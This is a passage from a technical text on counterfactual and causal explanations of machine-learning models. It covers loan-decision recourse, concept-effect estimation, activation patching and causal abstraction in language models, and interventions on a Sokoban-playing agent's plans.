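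With the recommended distance, the search didn't change earlier grades. For three students it changed only the exam score. For the two black students it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would have altered the prediction.

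A nearby input can also be unrealistic. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier labels differently after a change people barely notice. These images probably fall just outside the range of real photographs. Many later methods add a plausibility constraint, such as accepting only inputs that resemble the training data.

### Several answers, and what they guarantee

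A single explanation may involve something the person can't change, even though a different change would also have altered the prediction. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several explanations, which can be collected by running the search from different starting points.

Critics can object that the choice among equally near changes is arbitrary. If the distance counts a unit of savings as twice a unit of income, then raising income to 6, raising savings to 6, and every mixture of the two are equally near. The lender could tell one applicant about her income and an identical applicant about her savings. Wachter and colleagues reply that the choice should depend on the case, including what the person is able to do. That is reasonable, but in practice the organisation that made the decision will usually make this choice too.

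Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study what different kinds of answer can guarantee by listing nine desirable properties of explanation methods and proving that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them. In their example, a model chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It always chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

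On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the model chooses the cinema. Changing "reading" to "skiing" changes the choice to the mountains, so "if she had liked skiing" is a valid counterfactual explanation. But it depends on the freezing weather, because on mild days the model chooses the cinema even if the friend likes skiing. Amgoud and Cooper call such an explanation a credulous reason. "If it had been hot" is a sceptical reason, because the model never chooses the cinema on a hot day, whatever the friend likes.

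They show that nearly all existing methods give credulous reasons, including every method that minimises a distance. The lender's "income 6" is credulous because an applicant with income 6 and savings of 1 would score only 8. A friend who hears the applicant's explanation and aims for the same income could still be refused.

Both kinds of reason are sufficient reasons, meaning new values that would change the output. A necessary reason is a part of the present input for which any change would change the output. Heat is a necessary reason for going to the beach. The cinema trip has no necessary reason, because the model would still choose the cinema if only the temperature became mild, if only the activity became climbing, or if the temperature became mild and the activity became skiing.

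Amgoud and Cooper find five types of explanation in all: these three, and two that describe a whole class of outputs instead of one case. Their impossibility theorems include the following:

- No method can find a necessary reason for every input.
- If a method always returns an answer and lists only new values, some of its answers must depend on features that stay the same.
- Such a method also can't always give the same non-empty explanation to everybody who received the same decision.

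Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people best because one short statement covers many possible changes. They infer this from earlier research on people's preference for short explanations. But a necessary reason leaves out the new value a feature should take, which a refused applicant most needs to know. The axioms allow any feature to change without affecting the others, so the guarantees apply to edited inputs and not to changes in the world.

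### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is false. They list several differences between causal inference, which looks for the "then" part, and explainable AI, which looks for the "if" part.

| | Causal inference | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A change, such as income 4 | A wanted output, such as a score of 14 |
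| Result | An outcome, here a score of 14 | A change, here income 6 |
| Main assumptions | How the data came about | The model is fixed and gives repeatable outputs |
| Usual level | An average over a group | One person |
| Signs of quality | Small standard errors, robustness checks | Few, small and realistic changes |

Causal inference usually has to settle for averages because a person, unlike a model's input, can't go through both conditions.

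Karimi and colleagues suggest calling explanations found by input searches "contrastive", because the searches ignore causal relations between features. The older name, "counterfactual", is still common, which makes it easy to mistake "your score would have been 14 with this input" for "your score would have been 14 if you had done this".

### Why an explanation is not yet advice

When an applicant asks how much more she needs to earn, the input search returns an income of 6. In practice, an income of 4 would be enough because her savings would rise too, so the suggested raise is twice what she needs. If she had followed the suggestion, her savings would have been 6 and her score 18.

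Following an explanation can also lower the applicant's score. Suppose the only better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, where savings fall by 0.6 for each extra unit of income. The input search doesn't use this information and still returns an income of 6. The applicant moves, earns 6, and sees her savings fall to 4 − 0.6·4 = 1.6. Her score is then 6 + 2·1.6 = 9.2, lower than before. Earning even more there would lower it further, since each extra unit of income adds 1 point directly and removes 1.2 through savings.

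Karimi and colleagues give a similar example about a farming team choosing where to plant rice. An explanation might suggest a higher field, but each extra 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1 degree, so the predicted yield may not change. They prove that changing the features that an explanation names is generally guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if those features don't affect other features.

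People can sometimes block those effects. The applicant in the expensive city could keep her savings at 4 by sharing a room, and her score would then be 14, as predicted. But sharing a room takes effort, and the distance used in the input search doesn't include that effort because the savings field hasn't changed.

### Searching over actions in the world

Algorithmic recourse is the task of finding actions that would let someone reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi and colleagues treat each set of actions A as a world intervention and solve

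min over A: cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x) and x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x)).

Here h is the yes-or-no decision, cost measures the person's effort, and x_A is the input the person would have after acting. The last condition is the three-step counterfactual calculation. When noise is simply added to each equation, a feature that the person doesn't act on changes only as much as its causes require:

new value = old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes),

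where f is the part of the feature's equation that depends on its causes. For the applicant's savings at income 4, this gives 4 + 0.5·4 − 0.5·2 = 5.

The search must also be limited to a set of permitted actions that reflects how each feature can change. Some features, such as race, can't change, and age can only increase. A person can change their bank balance directly, but their credit score changes only as a result of other changes.

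The predicted score also depends on how an action is modeled. The do-operation replaces the savings equation, as if the applicant stopped saving from her income. But if her family gives her money, she will probably keep saving as before. Karimi and colleagues model such a gift as an additive intervention, which adds an amount to her savings and keeps the equation. With a raise of 1 and a gift of 1, her savings become 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 and her score is 14. Using the do-operation to set her income to 3 and her savings to 5 would give only 13.

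Karimi and colleagues tested the method on German credit data with four features: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. They assumed a causal graph and estimated its equations by linear regression. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual explanation required him to be 38, which meant waiting six years. Using the causal search, they found that he could instead apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than waiting six years.

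For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, acting on counterfactual explanations required changes that were on average 39 per cent larger than those in the causal recommendations when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent larger when it was a decision tree. Each change was measured as a fraction of the feature's range. Some advantage for the causal recommendations is unavoidable, because the causal search finds the smallest change among all permitted actions, including any that an explanation suggests. The size of the advantage depends on this measure and on the fitted equations, and nobody in the experiment tried to follow the advice.

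### When the causal model is only partly known

A lender rarely knows the true equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without those equations if the action affects other features. Neither more data nor randomised experiments remove the problem.

A variation on the loan example shows why. Suppose U2, the part of savings that income doesn't explain, is distributed symmetrically around zero. In one world, savings are 0.5·X1 + U2 at every income. In another, the sign of U2 flips at incomes above 3, so someone who would save more than average at a low income would save less than average at a high one. The flip doesn't change the distribution of savings at any income, so surveys and experiments would give the same results in both worlds. But if the applicant, whose U2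 is 3, had had an income of 4, she would have had savings of 5 and a score of 14 in the first world, and savings of −1 and a score of 2 in the second.

The paper therefore replaces the guarantee with a high probability of success and offers two methods that require only a causal graph and data. One assumes additive Gaussian noise and averages over many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data. It recommends an action only if the expected approval probability exceeds one half by a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty.

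The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It averages the effect of an action over people who share all the features that the action can't affect. Changing the applicant's income can affect every feature, so the method averages over everybody. If everyone's income were x, the average score would be 2·x, and the method would recommend an income of 7. In the original model, she would need an income of only 4 because her savings are unusually high, but the method ignores them.

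The researchers tested these methods on data generated from equations they had chosen, and checked how often each recommendation changed the decision. Three of the simulations had three variables. A fourth imitated a loan application with seven variables, including income, savings and education, and used a logistic regression to make the decision.

| Percentage of recommendations that worked | Linear | Curved | Non-additive noise | Seven-variable loan |
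|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted set of linear equations | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 |
| One fitted set of flexible equations | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 |
| Average over many equations | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Average over similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

Relying on a single fitted set of equations was risky, although the linear equations succeeded much more often on the loan task with two other types of classifier (80 and 94 per cent of the time). The safer methods recommended larger changes. In the loan test shown in the table, the average change was 15.8 per cent of a feature's range when the true equations were known, 18.0 per cent for the method that averaged over many equations and 23.7 per cent for the one that averaged over similar people. All the methods received the correct causal graph, and there were no hidden common causes, so the success rates would probably be lower in a real bank.

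The choice between the two methods also depends on what the noise represents. If the applicant has high savings because she is thrifty, she will probably still be thrifty when she reapplies, so a calculation that keeps her noise fixed is appropriate. If the noise reflects circumstances that may change between applications, the group average is more appropriate.

### When the model or the circumstances change

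Advice takes time to follow, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the new model gives savings a weight of 1.5 instead of 2. The applicant who raised her income to 4 and her savings to 5 now scores 4 + 1.5·5 = 11.5, and the lender refuses her again. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that banks update their models frequently, while most explanation methods assume the model stays the same.

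Aiming above the threshold gives some protection. An income of 6 with savings of 6 would still score 15 under the new model, but reaching that income requires twice the raise. Verma and colleagues recommend an interactive service that updates its suggestions as people's situations change. They also warn that someone who sends it many queries could learn about the model's private training data.

Every method also relies on assumptions about what people can do. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a model that uses income and years in the current job rejects an applicant and suggests a higher income. She changes jobs to earn more, which resets her years in the job to zero, and the model rejects her again. An interactive service could have warned her if she had described her plan first. A causal search can make the same mistake if it treats income as something a person can change by itself.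 Karimi and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper on recourse that a single action may change several features at once, but leave this for later work.

Wachter and colleagues defend leaving out the causal model by arguing that accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactual explanations can be useful without them. Karimi and colleagues reply that recommending actions without a causal model still involves a causal assumption, either that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort.

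Both sides agree that counterfactual explanations are useful for finding errors in a person's records. Suppose the applicant earns 6, but a clerk typed 2. The explanation "if your income had been 6, your score would have been 14" would lead her to the mistake. Correcting it changes one field in her file without changing her actual circumstances, so the input intervention gives the right answer here.

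## Intervening on concepts and on a network's internal activations

A lender's model has a field for income, but an image classifier receives only pixels. Whether the classifier uses cars to recognise bicycles is a question about a concept, a property that people have a name for but that no single input represents. Editing a pixel does not remove a car, so to answer the question a researcher has to change either whatever produces the pixels or something inside the network.

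### The effect of a concept on a prediction

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, work upstream. In their structural causal model, concepts such as cars, bicycles or night-time cause the image I, and the classifier f turns the image into a prediction. The causal concept effect of C is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

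the average difference in output between images generated with the concept and images generated without it. The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. If night-time makes streetlights come on, the effect of night-time leaves out the lights, just as the applicant's score of 12 left out the savings that a higher income would bring.

Goyal and colleagues show why averages over existing images are not enough to measure a concept's effect. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using a data set in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red. The network learnt to ignore colour, and repainting a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. They also tested TCAV, a method that finds a direction in the network's internal activations associated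 with a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to it. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 despite the zero effect.

Repainting a bar is easy, but replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same pose is not. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from it. Theirs also takes the concept as an input. One method draws a random code and generates two images from it, with and without the concept. Another starts from a real image, infers its code, and generates a counterpart with the concept switched. On the bars, the true effect was available for comparison:

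| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and counterpart | Difference of plain averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Generating both images worked well, while starting from real images missed most of the effect in the last row. The autoencoder learns from the same confounded data as the classifier, so it may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the estimates with two labels: the class label, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a random label unrelated to the image should have none. Failing either check suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate that passes both could still be wrong.

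### Testing concept explanations on edited reviews

People can make edits that a text generator can't be trusted to make. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. Each aspect could become positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, each with labels and star ratings from five people. For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority of the labels matched the intended change.

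For two versions of a review, x and x′, the effect of the edit on a classifier N is N(x′) − N(x). An explanation method also predicts this effect, usually without seeing x′. Its error is the average distance between the two:

error = (1/|D|) · Σ distance(actual effect, predicted effect),

where the sum runs over the set D of edited pairs.

The edits also let researchers compare the classifier with its human raters. Changing the sentiment about the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model from 2018, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but the effect of service was about 45 per cent larger for BERT than for people.

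They compared the explanation methods with a simple baseline, which looks for another real review with the same aspect labels as the edited text and uses it in place of the edited text. The errors for BERT, predicting one to five stars, were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | How it works | Error in direction | Error in size | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Compares two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
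| Baseline | Substitutes a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model from aspect labels to outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from internal numbers | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | Compares plain averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the model without the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a concept direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
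| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among concepts by Shapley value | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

No method estimated the size of the effect better than the baseline, and TCAV did no better than chance at predicting its direction. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the baseline and S-Learner use information about which change was made and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM use neither. INLP and CausaLM can also only estimate the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it from negative to positive. Still, restaurant reviews are an easy case, so methods that fail on them are unlikely to do well where the concepts are harder to separate.

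### Copying an activation from one run to another

A network computes its output in layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A popular way to intervene on them is activation patching, which overwrites activations in one run with saved ones from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It is also called causal tracing, resample ablation or interchange intervention.

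*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that can state where landmarks are.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations. Call this the normal run.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". This is the altered run.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace one activation with its saved value from the normal run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
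4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A convenient measure is the gap between the two answers' logits, which are the raw scores the model gives possible next words before converting them into probabilities. If the gap moves towards "Paris", the copied activation contained information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers could use it. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, researchers normally repeat the experiment across layers, word positions and pairs of prompts, because a single patch shows little.

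### Direct and indirect effects

The activation is a mediator between the prompt and the output, so patching can separate the effect that passes through it from the rest. Let Z(x) be the activation that prompt x produces, and let Y(x, z) be the output gap when the prompt is x and the activation is set to z. With x1 as the normal prompt and x0 as the altered one,

total effect = Y(x1, Z(x1)) − Y(x0, Z(x0))
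natural indirect effect = Y(x0, Z(x1)) − Y(x0, Z(x0))
natural direct effect = Y(x1, Z(x0)) − Y(x0, Z(x0)).

Suppose the gap is 4 in the normal run, 0 in the altered run, and 3 in the altered run with the normal activation patched in. The total effect is 4 − 0 = 4 and the indirect effect is 3 − 0 = 3, so the patch restores three quarters of the gap.

It is tempting to conclude that the direct effect is the remaining 1, but measuring it takes another run, in which the normal prompt receives the altered activation. If the gap in that run is 1, the effects do add up to 4. But suppose that two components, a and b, carry the same information, and that

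gap = 3a + 3b − 2ab,

where a and b are both 1 in the normal run and 0 in the altered run. Copying the normal value of a into the altered run gives 3, as before. Copying the altered value of a into the normal run also gives 3, because b is still there. The direct effect is then 3, and the two effects add up to 6. The patch into the altered run shows that a is nearly sufficient to restore the answer, while the patch into the normal run shows that the answer hardly needs it.

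The opposite happens if gap = 4ab, because both components are then needed. Restoring either one alone gives 0, so a researcher who patched only into the altered run would conclude that neither matters. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that real language models also have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is disabled.

Researchers can run a network under both conditions, unlike a patient, so they can compute its natural direct and indirect effects exactly. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used this to measure how much of a gender edit's effect on a language model's gender bias passes through particular components. It reports relative changes (the new output divided by the original, minus 1), which would not work in the example above because the original gap is 0.

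The result of a patch also depends on how the researcher measures the output. If the model is choosing between only two words, reducing the gap between their logits from 4 to 3 lowers the preferred word's probability from 98 to 95 per cent, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the probability from 73 to 50 per cent. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures, and different ways of altering the prompt, could lead to different conclusions about a network. It also gives tentative evidence that some alterations push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

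The proposal *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a sample checklist for reviewers of patching studies. The reviewer checks that the altered prompts resemble ordinary ones, reproduces some of the patches, and repeats the analysis with other measures, prompts and random seeds. The checklist is meant as a starting point for discussion.

### When a network implements a simpler causal model

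Patching can locate information without revealing what the network computes from it. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), lets researchers test claims about that computation. A researcher proposes a simple causal model and an alignment, which states where the network stores each of the model's variables. The researcher then makes the same intervention in the model and the network and checks whether the results match.

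A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might first compute S = a + b and then add c, or it might first compute T = b + c and then add a. Both methods give the right answer for every input, so checking the network's outputs can't show which one it uses.

An interchange intervention can distinguish between a network that adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two, and one that first computes T, the sum of the last two. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (4, 5, 7). In the model with S, the source gives S = 9, and putting that value into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the model with T, the source gives T = 12, and the base calculation becomes 1 + 12 = 13. The researcher runs the network on the base input with the activations at the proposed location copied from the source run. An output of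 12 supports the hypothesis that this location stores S, and an output of 13 supports the hypothesis that it stores T.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, defines the simple model as an abstraction of the network under a given alignment when every interchange intervention on the model gives the same output as the matching intervention on the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of these interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion for which the two outputs match.

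A perfect score on a sample does not show that every intervention would match. After 100 randomly chosen tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and repeatedly checking the results to decide when to stop weakens that guarantee. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation for causal claims about networks. The term describes statistical guarantees that hold no matter when the researcher stops.

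A variable may also be spread over many neurons, each of which has several roles. Researchers then look for a direction, a weighted combination of activations, and patch only along that direction. If act_A and act_B are the activations in the source and base runs and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B)·v,

where p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the two runs. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Distributed alignment search finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patched network gives the outputs that the simple model predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

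### Patching through a dormant pathway

A search that succeeds by changing the output may find a direction that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3.

The unit h1 contains the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h2 is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h3 passes the input to the output.

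With inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from 5 into 1 along an equal mixture of h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would also give 5, but this patch left h3 unchanged. Instead, it transferred part of the difference in h1 between the two inputs to h2, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name as the giver of something. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the correct recipient is Mary. Earlier research had traced how the model tracks the position of the repeated name and found no significant contribution from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block in layer 8. Distributed alignment search still found a direction there. For comparison,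 the researchers also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit gap between the correct name and the repeated one, and how often it made the model output the repeated name.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
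| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. If the direction carries the signal, removing this part should make no difference, but removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block.

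Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to h3 in the copying network. After they remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the unit that carries the signal would fail the test. But this result depends on scaling, because the remaining part of h3 has a length of only 0.45 and patching along a shortened vector transfers a fraction of the difference. When what remains of h3 or of the suspicious mixture is rescaled to length 1, patching along it gives 5. The copying network is too simple for the test to separate good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units gives the mixture the same role as h3.

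Wu and colleagues have a better argument about GPT-2. They consider switching 4 per cent of the answers a failure to find anything, given that a study of Alpaca switched about 85 per cent. They add that a logit gap can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the logit gap because several components often share a signal, and three components of this strength would together change the answer.

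Despite the dispute over words, the two groups agree about where the information is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found accuracy of about 4 per cent in the MLP block and 70 per cent in the residual stream. Accuracy rose from about 11 to 69 per cent across layer 8, mostly because of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Patching the whole block as well as the direction would have exposed the weak result. Testing on new examples would also have exposed it, and Wu and colleagues consider such testing essential because a direction fitted to a single pair of facts may only reproduce the source's answer.

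### Several explanations that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one explanation can pass the tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

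The network was small enough to search exhaustively. One search looked first for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when the rest is deleted, and then for logical steps that matched each neuron's values. It found 85 perfect circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. Another search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where their steps might be stored. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

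As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search for alignments. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

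In causal-model terms, the explanation is not identifiable from these tests, even though each intervention has an exact result. Someone who wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does so reliably, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, and suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that large language models might behave differently, but say that anyone who believes they do should show why.

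The mapping between the network and the simple model can also produce a good match by itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues show that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if any mapping is allowed. Using flexible non-linear mappings, they achieved interchange intervention accuracy above 80 per cent on randomly initialised models, which had not learnt anything.

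In a simplified case, a layer still contains all the information in the input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then decode the input and calculate a + b itself, and the result is treated as the network's variable S. The intervention can use whatever activation makes the later layers give the required output, even if the network never adds a and b. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as the directions above, but they may then miss information that the network stores non-linearly. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much higher the trained network scores.

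### Editing an agent's plan

Editing an agent's internal activations can affect a whole sequence of its actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. The agent learnt by trial and error over 250 million moves without being given a model of the game's rules, so it was unclear whether it planned ahead or relied on learnt habits.

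The agent's network has three layers with memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the 32 numbers for one square as input. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all. The other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than similar classifiers that took the board itself as input. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

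A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. For each answer k that a probe can give, such as "down" or "never", the probe has a vector w_k of 32 numbers, and the researchers changed the numbers g for a square to

g′ = g + w_k.

They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, and the direction edit until the agent or box had made that move. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did. They compared the results with those of random vectors of similar size.

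| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes pushed the agent off the short route too, so merely disturbing the network can be enough. Their success varied widely between sets, and the probe vectors were much more reliable, especially in the last layer. The agent also went on to finish the puzzle, which would be unlikely if the edits had only confused it.

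In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded from the network changed along with the behaviour. This was almost certain to happen on the edited squares, because the researchers had added the probe's own vectors there. Changes on the other squares are better evidence that the agent formed a new plan. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans became more accurate during the wait, which is further evidence that the agent plans. Earlier in training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time its plans could first be decoded, though this is only a correlation.

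Patching a classifier changes one output, but each move by the Sokoban agent changes the board it sees next. The success rates therefore measure the combined effect of the repeated edits and the new positions they led to, and they don't show whether a single edit at the start would have been enough. Changing only the environment, by walling off the short route, would also have made the agent take the long one, but it could not have shown that the agent's choice depended on the edited activations.

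## Explaining an agent's action when past actions shape present observations

Because an agent's actions affect what it observes next, explaining one of them takes a causal model that covers several time steps.

### The loop unrolled over time

At each step the agent observes the world, updates its memory and acts, and the action helps to produce the next state of the world. A causal graph can't contain a loop, so researchers unroll this one by giving every variable a separate copy at each step. With W for the world state, O for the observation, M for the memory and A for the action, the first two steps are:

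```
Step 1:          W1 → O1 → M1 → A1
Between steps:   W1 → W2    A1 → W2    M1 → M2
Step 2:          W2 → O2 → M2 → A2
```

A predictor's graph has no arrow like A1 → W2. The arrow M1 → M2 also matters, because it lets an old observation affect a new action after all traces of the observation have disappeared from the world.

An analyst can still isolate one step, treat the observation O2 and memory M1 as inputs and the action A2 as the output, and apply any method made for predictors. The result correctly describes the policy as a function, but it can mislead as an explanation of what the agent did. The agent's earlier actions partly determine the input. For example, a car may be slow now because its agent braked a moment ago. The effect of a changed input also continues beyond A2, through the next state of the world and every later action. Finally, editing an observation may create a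 situation that the agent could never have reached, for example because the memory no longer matches the observation.

### One change, four effects

Suppose an agent without memory drives a car down a hill. It brakes (a = 1) when the speed is at least 10 and otherwise does nothing (a = 0), and

next speed = speed + 3 − 5a.

| First speed | First action | Second speed | Second action | Total braking |
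|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, first action held at 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the first speed from 9 to 10 has a different effect depending on what one measures and what one holds fixed.

| Measured quantity | Effect | Name |
|---|---|---|
| First action | +1 | One-step effect |
| Second action | −1 | Total effect on a later action |
| Second action, first action held at 0 | 0 | Controlled direct effect |
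| Braking over both steps | 0 | Whole-episode effect |

A controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when a mediator is fixed at a chosen value. Here the mediator is the first action, and fixing it leaves no effect, so the whole effect of −1 passes through it. The faster car brakes immediately and then doesn't need to brake at the next step. "It didn't brake because the speed was 8" is a correct one-step explanation of the second action, but it doesn't explain why the speed was 8.

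The whole-episode effect depends on when the episode ends. Over six steps, the car that starts at 10 brakes four times and the car that starts at 9 brakes three times, so the effect is 1 instead of 0.

Intervening on an agent's input changes what the agent observes next, because its action affects the world, whereas intervening on a predictor's input affects only the output. For example, if the speedometer shows 10 when the true speed is 9, the agent brakes and the true speed falls to 7, which changes the agent's next observation.

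An edited observation can be unreachable. For example, if the agent has a second input that records whether it braked at the previous step, it will never observe "just braked, speed 5". It brakes only at speeds of 10 or more, and braking lowers the speed by 2, so the speed after braking is at least 8. A speed of 5 just after braking would occur under a policy that braked at 7, so whether an observation is realistic depends on the agent's policy as well as on the physics of the car.

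### Causal importance across time steps

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how strongly a feature of the state affects an action at the same step or a later one. They need a causal graph and a set of trajectories from the agent. They apply the counterfactual calculation of abduction, action and prediction to the unrolled loop:

1. Fit an equation for each variable to the trajectories, in the form V = f(direct causes) + U. The causes may include other features at the same step, as well as features and actions from the step before. Every feature counts as a direct cause of the action.
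2. In the case to explain, add a small amount δ to one feature and calculate the counterfactual action.
3. Compare the actions:

importance = |new action − actual action| / δ.

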